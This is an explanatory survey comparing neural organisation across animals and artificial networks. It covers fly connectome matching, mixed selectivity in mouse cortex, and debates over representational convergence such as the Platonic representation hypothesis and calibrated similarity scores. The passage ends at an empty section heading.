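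Posani and colleagues think the mixing is useful. If one neuron responds to red things and another to circles, no weighted sum of the two can single out the stimuli that are either both red and circular or neither. Adding a third neuron that responds only to red circles makes this possible. The more varied the mixtures, the more such distinctions a later neuron can draw without any change to the neurons that feed it. In the mouse data, weighted sums of the activity in each region could make more than 90% of the possible distinctions between task conditions. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped to collect the recordings but took no part in the analysis, offered The Transmitter a different reason for the mixing. She said a loosely organised brain is easier to build because nerve fibres don't have to find exact targets.

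The study can't rule out that neurons fall into types according to something the researchers didn't measure, because the eight variables explained on average only about 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity. The mice also did only one task. Earlier studies had reported groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of rats that specialised in confidence, reward and other things. Posani's colleague Liam Paninski replies that researchers who lower one electrode at a time tend to miss the quieter, less selective cells nearby. The team is now looking for the same pattern in recordings from humans.

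Even if the pattern holds in people, a region with mixed neurons may still be a module in the sense that damage to it impairs some abilities and spares others. The region may be needed for language but not for arithmetic, even if no two of its neurons do the same job. The mouse results count against the finer claim that specialisation extends down to individual neurons, so that each can be assigned a specific function.

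Recent results support a mixed account of human visual cortex, which includes the face area, with both distinct regions and organization that crosses their borders. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026) extracted the main dimensions of people's responses to natural photographs without using any information about categories, and still found the known category-selective areas. Each area also responded to more varied features, which formed small clusters inside it, and some dimensions formed continuous maps that crossed its borders. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) goes further and treats the areas for faces, bodies, scenes and words as parts of one integrated code. *Distinct gradients of cortical architecture capture visual representations and behavior* (2026) reports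 both kinds of structure in the tissue itself. One gradual change in the thickness and density of visual cortex orders its regions from early to late, while a second separates regions at the same level into distinct zones.

Leading researchers on both sides, including Kanwisher and Fusi, together wrote *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code* (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, 2026) to explain why their findings appear to conflict. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to loose definitions and to the fact that some researchers study the responses of single neurons while others study the geometry of whole populations. Many of the disputed properties also depend on which variables a researcher picks. A neuron that looks mixed when described by colour and shape may look specialised when described by some combination of the two.

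## Wiring diagrams compared across individual animals

Brain scans are too coarse to distinguish single neurons. They can show that two people have a language network in much the same place, but not whether the same kinds of cells make the same connections inside it. Comparing those connections requires a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. With them, researchers can pick a neuron in one animal, look for its counterpart in another and check whether the two connect to corresponding neurons.

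### Making a connectome

Synapses are so small that researchers need electron microscopes to map them. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of the spinal cord) of one adult female fruit fly. They cut the tissue into 7,010 slices about 45 nanometres thick, collected them on a tape and imaged each one. Software aligned the images into a three-dimensional volume, traced the neurons through it and marked the synapses. Automatic tracing sometimes cuts a neuron in two or fuses it with a neighbour, so 155 people spent 38.6 person-years over about three and a half years correcting the result.

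The method began with a much smaller animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*. *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* describes how Sydney Brenner and his colleagues began studying it in the 1960s. Because the worm is about a millimetre long, they had a reasonable chance of tracing its whole nervous system by hand.

Even a finished map has gaps. Bates and colleagues could identify the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses they detected. Each of the others involves at least one fragment that no one has yet attached to a neuron.

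A connectome normally describes one animal, because mapping a brain destroys it and a fly-sized map takes decades of labour. Critics have long objected that one specimen may not be typical of its species. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the fly map they had worked on with a second fly to see whether the first was a "snowflake", meaning unique to that animal.

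### Matching the neurons of two flies

The first map, FlyWire, covers the whole brain of a female fly and contains 139,255 neurons. The second, the hemibrain, covers about half of the central brain of another female fly and contains roughly 25,000 neurons. FlyWire includes both sides of the brain, so Schlegel and colleagues had three hemispheres from two animals and could check whether two flies differ more than the left and right sides of one fly do.

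The team that made the hemibrain had sorted its neurons into 5,235 cell types, mainly by shape. Schlegel and colleagues tested each type by checking whether a distinct group of neurons with the same properties appeared on both sides of the FlyWire brain. They warped the hemibrain neurons into FlyWire's coordinates, much as imaging researchers warp scans onto a template. A program then scored how closely the shapes of any two neurons matched, and people reviewed the best candidates.

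Single neurons matched much better than cell types did. Schlegel and colleagues estimated, from a sample they checked by eye, that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. They found 2,920 of the hemibrain cell types (56%) unambiguously and another 664 (13%) only after merging or splitting types. They could not find the remaining 1,651 (32%).

Some of these failures occurred because the edge of the hemibrain volume cuts neurons short, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason. Often several similar types lay next to each other, and a neuron in one brain resembled members of two or three types in the other. Nearly every neuron had a counterpart, but the boundaries drawn between types in one brain did not hold in the other. With only one brain, even experts could not tell whether a difference between two types would recur in other animals or was peculiar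 to that individual.

Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed a definition of neuron type that requires at least two brains. Neurons count as one type if each of them resembles a particular group in a second brain more closely than it resembles anything else in its own brain. The definition can split a type as well as merge several. For example, each hemisphere has six AOTU063 neurons of the same shape, but their connections split them into two groups, each containing the same number of neurons from every hemisphere. The new definition sorted 897 neurons in a navigation centre into 114 types, whereas the hemibrain team had 146. Only 44% of the new types corresponded one-to-one to an old type, and a third recombined neurons from several old types.

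Types that researchers have checked in this way seem to need little revision. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) later matched a male fly to the female maps and had to revise the types of only about 4% of FlyWire neurons. The earlier difficulty also applies to artificial networks. Sorting the units of one trained network will produce groups, but a researcher cannot tell from that network alone which of them another training run would reproduce.

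The number of neurons in each type is similar from brain to brain but often not identical. About one type in six differed in number between the two sides of FlyWire, and about one in three differed between the two flies. Most of the differences were small, and they were rarest among types with few neurons. Of the matched types, 59% have a single neuron in each hemisphere. Of the neurons that were the only one of their type on each side of FlyWire, just 3% belonged to a type with more than one neuron in the hemibrain.

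Neurons occasionally take an unusual route. In FlyWire, a large bundle of fibres from two types of visual neuron follows the normal path on the right side of the brain, but on the left it loops around the wrong side of another structure and still reaches its usual targets. Schlegel and colleagues found such oddities, large or small, in only 0.4% of central brain neurons. Even in a brain, where neurons have physical positions, two circuits can have the same connections but different layouts.

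### Strong connections as a shared skeleton

With the types matched, Schlegel and colleagues could compare the wiring. They defined an edge as all the connections from one cell type to another, and its weight as the number of synapses in those connections. An edge can therefore recur in a second fly even if different individual cells within the types make the contacts, which makes this test more lenient than checking whether one particular cell contacts another.

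The comparison covered 572,980 edges that were present in at least one of the three hemispheres. FlyWire contained 53% of the hemibrain's edges. Within FlyWire, 61% of the edges in the left hemisphere also appeared in the right, and 59% of those in the right also appeared in the left. The wiring of two different flies was therefore only slightly less alike than that of the two hemispheres of one fly. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers expressed each edge's weight as a share of the receiving type's input, which corrects for differences in how complete the maps are.

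The more synapses an edge has, the more likely it is to recur in another hemisphere. An edge with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere and a 16% chance of appearing in both. An edge with more than ten synapses in any hemisphere appeared in the other two more than 90% of the time. These edges make up 16% of all edges but contain about 79% of all synapses.

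If one hemisphere had 100 edges, the percentages would imply roughly the following. The split of recurring edges between strong and weak is an estimate, because the published figures come from slightly different comparisons.

| Edges in one fly | Number | Share of synapses | Number that recur in another fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten synapses | 16 | 79% | about 15 |
| Ten synapses or fewer | 84 | 21% | about 38 |
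| All | 100 | 100% | 53 |

The second fly lacks almost half of the first fly's edges (47), and all but one or so of the missing edges are weak. Because an average strong edge has about 20 times as many synapses as an average weak one, the missing edges contain only about a fifth of the first fly's synapses, assuming that strong edges recur 90% of the time and weak ones 45% of the time.

The strong edges recur in nearly every individual, and most of the variation lies in the many weak edges. The cut-off of ten synapses is a convenience, since recurrence rises steadily with weight. Schlegel and colleagues also give a stricter threshold of 31 synapses, above which about 99% of edges recur.

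A connection between two cell types can recur in another fly but differ in strength. A connection with 30 synapses in the hemibrain has 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of such connections have fewer than 13 and one in twenty has only one or two. The left and right sides of the FlyWire brain agree more closely. A quarter of the connections with 30 synapses on the left have 21 or fewer on the right. Recurring connections therefore predict which cell types connect in another fly, but only roughly how strongly.

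In an earlier study of the fly's sense of smell, *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome* (2021), Schlegel, Bates and colleagues compared two brains and reached a similar result. They found that neurons of the same shape varied in their connections about as much within one brain as across two. The two halves of a brain share their genes and nearly all of their history, so much of the variation between flies probably doesn't depend on differences in genes or history. The two halves are a little like two training runs that differ only in their random seed.

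### Measurement error and biological variation

Two maps can also differ because of mistakes. The software misses some synapses and marks others that don't exist, and people attach more of the loose fragments to neurons in one map than in another. These errors affect weak edges most, since a single wrong detection can create or remove a one-synapse edge. So not all of the 47 missing edges in the example are real differences between flies.

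Schlegel and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by simulation. They started with an invented "true" connectome and randomly removed synapses to match the incompleteness of the maps. They then added and deleted synapses at the detection software's known error rates. Repeating this many times gave the range of weights that errors alone would produce for each edge. On average, 65% of the observed variability between the left and right sides of FlyWire fell within this range, and for the weakest edges the figure approached 100%. For example, errors alone could explain the difference in an edge with 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right. The researchers advise against interpreting differences of 30% or less.

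Some differences are too large for this explanation. One neuron that carries signals from the brain to the nerve cord receives 34 synapses from a certain cell type on the right side of FlyWire, but none from it on the left side or in the hemibrain. This difference is probably a real accident of development.

The figure of 65% applies to two sides of one brain, which were imaged with the same microscope. The hemibrain and FlyWire teams used different kinds of electron microscopy, so errors may account for a different share of the variability between their two flies. Berg and colleagues found an example of this problem in the first relay station for smell, where several classes of neuron appeared to receive different amounts of input in their male than in the FlyWire female. They could tell that this was probably not a sex difference only because they had a third brain, the hemibrain, which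 also came from a female but resembled the male. FlyWire was the outlier, very likely because of differences in imaging and tracing.

Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, made a cleaner comparison. They used the nerve cords of two males of the same genotype, which one group had mapped with the same techniques. They matched the neurons by wiring alone, without using their shapes. If $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in one fly and $B$ is the same table for the other, the aim is to find the pairing $\pi$ that makes the wiring overlap as much as possible:

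$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i,j} \min\!\left(A_{ij},\, B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)$$

This resembles the one-to-one matching of units in two artificial networks, but it compares connections rather than activity. A strict pairing cannot be right for every neuron, because 34% of the cell types that the two males share (1,174 of 3,425) contain different numbers of neurons in the two animals. A second step therefore lets a neuron switch to a better partner.

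Most neurons were about as similar in their connections to their counterpart in the other male as to their twin on the opposite side of the same animal, which agrees with the result for the two females. A method that searches for shared wiring will find some in any pair of networks, so its matches need an independent check, such as a comparison of the neurons' shapes. The researchers also matched neurons in a female nerve cord, and a reviewer examined 300 of these for which wiring and shape suggested different partners. The reviewer preferred the wiring match in 62% of cases and the shape match in 7%, and judged the two equally good in 26%.

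### A learning centre with a variable number of cells

The mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory in the insect brain, is the clearest exception to this regularity. Its main cells, the Kenyon cells, receive information about smells from about 130 neurons of 58 types. Each Kenyon cell takes input from only a few of these types, selected largely at random. FlyWire has 2,597 Kenyon cells on the right and 2,580 on the left, but the hemibrain has only 1,917. One class, KCg-m, is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the hemibrain. Earlier work showed that a lack of protein in the larval stage can increase the number of these cells, so the two flies may have had different diets.

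In both flies, KCg-m cells made 32% of the Kenyon cells' outgoing synapses and received 45% of their incoming ones, even though FlyWire had more KCg-m cells. Each cell in FlyWire therefore had a smaller share. A KCg-m cell in the hemibrain received input from 8.8 types of smell neuron on average, compared with fewer than six in FlyWire. Inhibition per cell fell along with excitation, so the balance between the two stayed about the same.

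Schlegel and colleagues then used a model of the circuit to calculate how many inputs per cell would best keep different smells apart. The best number was lower when there were more cells, as in the real flies, so the brain may be compensating for the extra cells. But in earlier experiments, when researchers genetically increased the number of Kenyon cells, the cells' inputs increased slightly, if anything. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on the nature and timing of the change and on the class of cells affected.

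A Kenyon cell with a random set of inputs has no exact counterpart in another fly. Certain proportions in the mushroom body do recur across flies, such as each cell class's share of the synapses and the ratio of excitation to inhibition. Two flies can therefore have the same kind of learning centre without having matching cells, just as two artificial networks can carry the same information in different units.

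### Male and female flies

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents the finished wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and correcting it by hand took about 44 person-years. Comparing it with the maps of female brains shows how much of the wiring common to individual flies is also shared between the sexes.

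The published paper's abstract lists 8,069 types that have the same form in both sexes, 138 that differ in form between the sexes, 289 found only in the male and 71 found only in the female. About 94% of the types are therefore the same in both sexes. The 2025 preprint gave lower counts (7,205, 114, 262 and 69) but about the same proportion. Berg and colleagues say in the preprint that the types that differ between the sexes are concentrated in the higher centres of the brain, while the neurons closest to the senses and muscles are largely the same.

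A few neurons that differ between two brains can affect the wiring of many others. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ in form, but 12% show differences in wiring. In the female brain, the figures are under 3% and 4%.

In females, for example, one type of neuron that responds to courtship song excites cells that open the vaginal plate, which allows mating. Males have the same neurons, with no clear difference in shape, but lack the cells that open the plate. Their neurons connect to a male-specific type from a group that promotes courtship and aggression. Someone who matched the neurons across the sexes by shape, or by the sounds they respond to, would find a perfect match but could still be wrong about what they do. In Trott's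 terms, the two neurons correspond in position and configuration but differ in their relations to other parts, and probably in function.

Bates and colleagues mapped the brain and nerve cord of another fly, a female, and linked 147,846 of its neurons to cell types from earlier maps or the literature. They then compared the relative strength of each connection between matched types. Connection strengths in this fly explained 73% of the variation ($R^2$) in the FlyWire brain and 77% in an earlier male nerve cord. These figures may slightly overstate the similarity between animals, because the researchers used similar wiring to match some of the neurons.

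### Worms with identical genes

Matching neurons is much easier in *C. elegans*. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and their cell bodies sit in such constant positions that researchers can recognise them from worm to worm. Schlegel and colleagues note that later connectomes and molecular data clearly support the 118 cell types inferred from the first worm.

Witvliet and colleagues (2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms. The overall shape of the brain was constant, but the connections differed substantially, making each brain partly unique. Worms, like flies, therefore combine a recurring plan with individual wiring, even when their genes are the same.

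The worm and fly results aren't directly comparable, for two reasons. First, the eight worms ranged in age from birth to adulthood, according to *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes*, which reuses the worm data. They may therefore differ because the nervous system changes as it grows. Second, an edge in the worm data joins two particular cells, which is a stricter definition than in the fly comparison. Even one chemical synapse between two cells counts as a connection, and in flies such weak connections are the least likely to recur.

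### Mouse and human cortex

Matsliah and colleagues point out that *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are the only two species with several connectomes to compare. A mouse brain has around 100 million neurons, too many to map completely with current methods. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe plans to map part of one, but say that mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is not yet feasible.

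Most types of fly neuron have one member in each hemisphere, but a mammal's cortex has very many neurons of each type, and none has a known counterpart in another individual. More data would not solve this problem. Researchers can compare whether two mice have the same types in similar proportions and whether those types tend to connect in the same way, but they cannot check whether a particular neuron has the same partners in both.

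Cell types are also less certain in mammals than in flies. Schlegel and colleagues write that researchers have combined several kinds of evidence to confirm catalogues of about 100 types in a few parts of the mammalian nervous system, such as the retina and the motor cortex. Large surveys of gene activity in the mouse brain have produced up to 5,000 clusters, but no one has yet shown which of these are the finest groups that recur in every mouse. Posani and colleagues found that neurons' responses vary continuously within most regions of mouse cortex, which suggests that some boundaries between types will be hard to draw, at least when they are based on what neurons respond to.

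Schlegel and colleagues describe the general expectation that structures below the cortex will prove more regular than the cortex. They add that the cortex does have recurring small circuits and some genetically and functionally regular elements. The mushroom body may be a better guide to the cortex than the rest of the fly brain, because it too has many similar cells whose exact inputs vary. If so, the features of the cortex that individual mammals share would be its cell types, their proportions and their typical connections. This is a guess by analogy, since nobody has compared two complete mammalian brains at this scale.

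### Few animals, and wiring without activity

The evidence for shared basic wiring comes from a few laboratory animals. Wild flies vary more in their genes and living conditions, and their wiring may vary more too. The total number of cells is also somewhat uncertain. *Sexual dimorphism in the cell number of the adult Drosophila brain*, a study of one wild-type strain, found a difference between the sexes, while the connectomes showed very similar numbers of neurons in males and females. The study lists possible reasons for the discrepancy, including differences in genotype, method and the kinds of cells counted, as well as variation between individuals.

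A connectome also records contacts between neurons, not their activity. Schlegel and colleagues assume that edges which matter for the brain's function will recur from fly to fly, but they say there is very limited evidence that stronger edges have larger effects. They also warn that edges below their threshold may contribute significantly. A fly could depend on some weak connections particular to it, for example to store what it has learned.

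Bates and colleagues followed signals through the wiring in their map to calculate how strongly each neuron could influence every other. They caution that these scores "do not demonstrate functional connections" and cannot replace experiments. Similarly, dense connections within a module don't show which abilities depend on it.

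## Activity patterns compared across separately trained networks

Connectomes don't record activity, but in an artificial network researchers can record the activity of every unit for any input. They can also retrain the same design from a new random start as often as they like. Most comparisons of separately trained networks therefore use activity, layer by layer.

### Corresponding layers

Before 2019, it was unclear whether the middle layers of two separately trained networks had much in common. Earlier studies had found little similarity, but Kornblith and colleagues suspected that the measures were at fault. They reasoned that if two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of the first should resemble the layer at the same depth in the second more than any other. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories, then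 counted how often each measure matched layers at the same depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear prediction and at most 15.1% for five variants of an older method, canonical correlation analysis.

The early layers also resembled each other across networks trained on different collections of photographs, but the later layers did not. Wider networks, which have more units per layer, were more alike than narrow ones.

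The agreement covered only part of each layer's activity. Two networks shared far fewer directions of greatest variation than the layer had units. Near the output they shared about ten, the same as the number of categories, so the similarity there may reflect little more than both networks keeping the ten categories apart.

### Depth, training time and unfamiliar images

In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues ran a much broader audit. They trained four designs of convolutional network, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, on two collections of photographs. They then compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed, using three methods, from strictest to most flexible: one-to-one matching, the best rotation and linear prediction. To limit computation, they recorded each filter's response only at the centre of the image, which may understate the agreement if one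 network's features sit slightly to the side of the other's.

All three scores fell from early to late layers. At every depth, the best rotation aligned two networks nearly as well as linear prediction did, so the networks shared most of their geometry as well as their information. One-to-one matching scored lower, but still above chance.

The decline in similarity with depth also appeared between networks of different designs and in vision transformers, but not in language models. Copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, stayed closely aligned from the first layer to the last when they differed only in their random seed. Deep layers are therefore not always more idiosyncratic.

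Kapoor and colleagues found that human visual cortex resembles the image networks in this respect. Among four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs in a scanner, alignment fell from the first visual area to the higher ones. Petre and colleagues had found the opposite trend for geometry, but they examined coarse differences between tasks across the whole cortex, whereas the photographs test finer distinctions within vision.

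The audit also tracked when the similarity arises. The networks trained for 80 or 100 epochs (passes through the training data), but nearly all the alignment between two networks appeared during the first epoch, well before their accuracy levelled off. Alignment between the language models also peaked early, after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, and then held steady or fell slightly, although their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

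Kapoor and colleagues conclude that input statistics and network design contribute more to alignment than the final solution to the task does. This counts against the idea that networks converge because a hard task has few solutions, but it isn't decisive. One epoch of ImageNet, the larger collection, contains more than a million labelled images, from which a network can learn a good deal about the task. The researchers didn't measure when within the epoch the alignment appeared, and they note that their scores may miss small later changes that matter for the task.

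The earliest layers of two networks are partly aligned even before training, because these layers do little more than pass on a nearly linear mixture of the pixels. Training changed this alignment very little and sometimes reduced it. High similarity in the first layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise. The early layers of different networks stayed about as similar to each other as on familiar images, but the deeper layers became less similar. Alignment in the deeper layers was lowest on the image sets where the networks made the most mistakes, while alignment in the early layers was hardly related to accuracy.

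The researchers' explanation is that early layers respond to edges and textures, which look much the same in a sketch as in a photograph, while later layers respond to features tied to the training task. Training also constrains a network only through the images it includes. Two networks trained on photographs of dogs can learn to respond similarly to each other on those photographs but not on silhouettes of dogs, where their random differences can have a larger effect. A similarity score therefore describes two networks on a particular set of stimuli and may not hold for others.

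### The Platonic representation hypothesis

All these comparisons involve networks with similar training. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went much further and proposed that networks with different designs, goals and even kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks recover more of the world behind them as they improve.

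To compare a network that reads text with one that sees images, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model received each picture and the language model its caption. The researchers then asked whether the two models agreed about which items are close together. Let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ items whose activity patterns lie nearest to that of item $i$ in the first model, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

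$$m(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

They used $k = 10$. A picture of a bridge scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model have captions among the ten nearest to the bridge's caption in the language model. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are or on anything outside the ten.

Language models that predicted text better had activity patterns more similar to those of the vision models. The similarity was higher still for CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures together with their captions. Language models whose activity patterns were more similar to those of vision models also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

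Huh and colleagues found a similar trend among 78 vision models, where the models that solved the most visual tasks were also the most alike. This evidence is harder to interpret because 49 of the models were small networks, each trained on a different collection of images, some of them artificial. The weak models may have differed from each other because their training images were very different.

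Even the highest agreement score between vision and language models was low, at 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They report that they switched to comparing neighbours because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. In their view, it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

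They suggest three pressures that could drive networks together:

1. Task generality. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer options.
2. Capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it and to find something close to it.
3. Simplicity. Training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks, which would otherwise have more ways to fit the same data.

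They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be complete. The world consists of separate events, and every picture or sentence identifies one event without any loss of information. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data and a suitable world, the best such network gives observations $a$ and $b$ activity patterns $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ whose inner product, a measure of similarity, is

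$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is large for things that occur together more often than chance would predict. Two events coincide equally often whether one photographs them or writes about them, so a vision network and a language network would end up with the same similarities.

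Real pictures and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They expect models to agree only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information. A small test supports this, since longer, more detailed captions raised the alignment between language and vision models. They also point out that researchers often build AI systems to resemble human thinking, which could make the systems alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

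Some philosophical critics accept the alignment but reject the Platonic reading of it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the proposed endpoint is unclear because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. At most, networks could converge to a particular way of representing that distribution, which would need a separate description.

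### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

A more damaging problem is that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are usually wider and deeper. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that both properties raise the scores even between networks that have nothing in common.

Width matters because CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. In a limited sample of stimuli, two unrelated units almost never have a covariance of exactly zero. Squaring makes each chance value positive, so the values add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose two independent layers have $d_X$ and $d_Y$ units, each with an average of zero and a variance of one, and the units within a layer are uncorrelated. If $C$ is the table of covariances between the layers across $n$ stimuli, then

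$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_X\,d_Y}{n-1}$$

CKA's denominator doesn't remove this effect. For two layers of $d$ units filled with independent random numbers, CKA over $n$ stimuli averages about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 stimuli, the average is 0.43 for layers of 768 units and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. With very many random units, all the stimuli lie about equally far apart in both networks, so the two geometries look alike. Units in real networks are partly redundant, which lowers this baseline, but it still rises with width.

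Counting shared neighbours largely avoids this problem. If two models are unrelated, the expected score is $k/(n-1)$, here 10/1,023, or about 0.01, however wide the layers are.

Depth inflates both kinds of score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and reported the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. Comparing more pairs is likely to raise the highest score that occurs by chance.

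Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the pictures in order and reassign the captions at random, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves each model's activity as it was. They use the same shuffle for every layer, search all the layer pairs again for the highest score, and repeat this several hundred times. The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. If $s$ is the score with the correct captions, the calibrated score is

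$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A result no better than chance becomes 0, and perfect agreement stays at 1.

This example compares one layer from each of two models, first for a narrow pair and then for a wide pair. The raw scores are invented. The thresholds are those for random activity with 1,024 stimuli. Each is close to the average shuffled score because scores vary so little between shuffles.

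| Measure | Units per layer | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 768 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| CKA | 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Shared neighbours | 768 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Shared neighbours | 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Raw CKA is much higher for the pair of wide models than for the narrow pair, but the difference disappears after calibration. The shared-neighbour score is twice as high for the wide pair, and calibration hardly changes it.

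Gröger and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They repeated the comparison of pictures and captions across 204 pairs, formed from 12 language models and 17 vision models, and correlated each similarity score with the language models' ability. Calibration cut the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure based on the best rotation, which they tested on fewer models. For shared neighbours, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They found the same contrast when they replaced the pictures with videos.

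The calibration removed most of the trend on global measures, which use the distances or similarities between all items, but all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both global and local measures. A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, although a version of CKA with its own correction for small samples fell from 0.65 to −0.01. As models improve, they increasingly place the same items near each other, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that their whole geometries become more alike.

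The distances between those neighbours do not match across networks. When Gröger and colleagues used a form of CKA that depends almost entirely on the distances between very close items, most pairs of models were no more similar than expected by chance. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They see this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same full geometry would also have the same neighbours.

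The result fits what Kapoor and colleagues saw in language models, where the best-rotation score stopped rising long before the models stopped improving. Width and depth can't have caused this trend, because they stay fixed while a model trains.

The correction also casts doubt on Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CKA approaches 1 as networks get wider, because width alone could produce that increase. Their main result is safer. To pass their check, a layer had to be more similar to its counterpart in another network than to that network's other layers, and a general rise in scores wouldn't make the counterpart score highest.

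### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once by switching from shared neighbours to CKA. Shared neighbours is a local measure that depends only on which items are related, while CKA is a global measure that depends on how strongly they are related. The trend might have faded because CKA is global or because it uses numerical distances.

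To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They chose the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. One can build it by adding links from shortest to longest and skipping any link between items that are already connected. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. If the items form two tight clusters, the ten nearest neighbours of every item may lie within its own cluster, but the tree must include a link between the clusters.

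After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally grew with the size of the models. You and colleagues then required the two models to agree on distances as well. They gave each shared neighbour or link between items $i$ and $j$ a weight of

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X(i,j) - \log D_Y(i,j)|}{t}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances in the two models after rescaling to a common range, and a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. At $t = 1$, the average calibrated scores kept 86% of their original value for neighbours and 83% for tree links. At $t = 0.1$, they kept 39% and 35%, and at $t = 0.01$ only about 6% and 5%.

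Some of this drop is automatic, because a stricter test can only lower the weights. At $t = 0.01$, even a 1% difference in distance cuts a link's weight by almost two-thirds, which is a severe test for comparing a vision model with a language model. The trend with ability is more informative, since a uniform drop in scores would leave it unchanged. Within families of language models, the rank correlation between size and shared neighbours fell from 0.74 at $t = 1$ to 0.29 at the strictest setting, and the correlation for tree links fell from 0.65 to 0.13. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relational structure, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

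This does more to extend the Aristotelian hypothesis than to defend the Platonic one. Huh and colleagues wrote in their abstract that larger models "measure distance between datapoints in a more and more alike way". The results of You and colleagues, like those of Gröger and colleagues, count against a strict reading of that sentence.

The spanning tree also captures less global structure than its name suggests. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Each link can account for at most two of the 1,024 items, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join an item to its nearest neighbour. It's therefore unsurprising that the tree score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues acknowledge that the links need not be long and that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry.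 A more convincing test would leave out nearest neighbours and compare how two models arrange whole groups of items, for example whether both place animals nearer to plants than to vehicles.

The studies also share much of their evidence. All three used 1,024 pictures and captions from the same Wikipedia collection, and their main comparisons used mostly the same families of language models, none newer than 2023. You et al. found the same pattern with videos, but that result doesn't show whether the trend continues in the far more capable models of 2026.

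### Shared information and working parts

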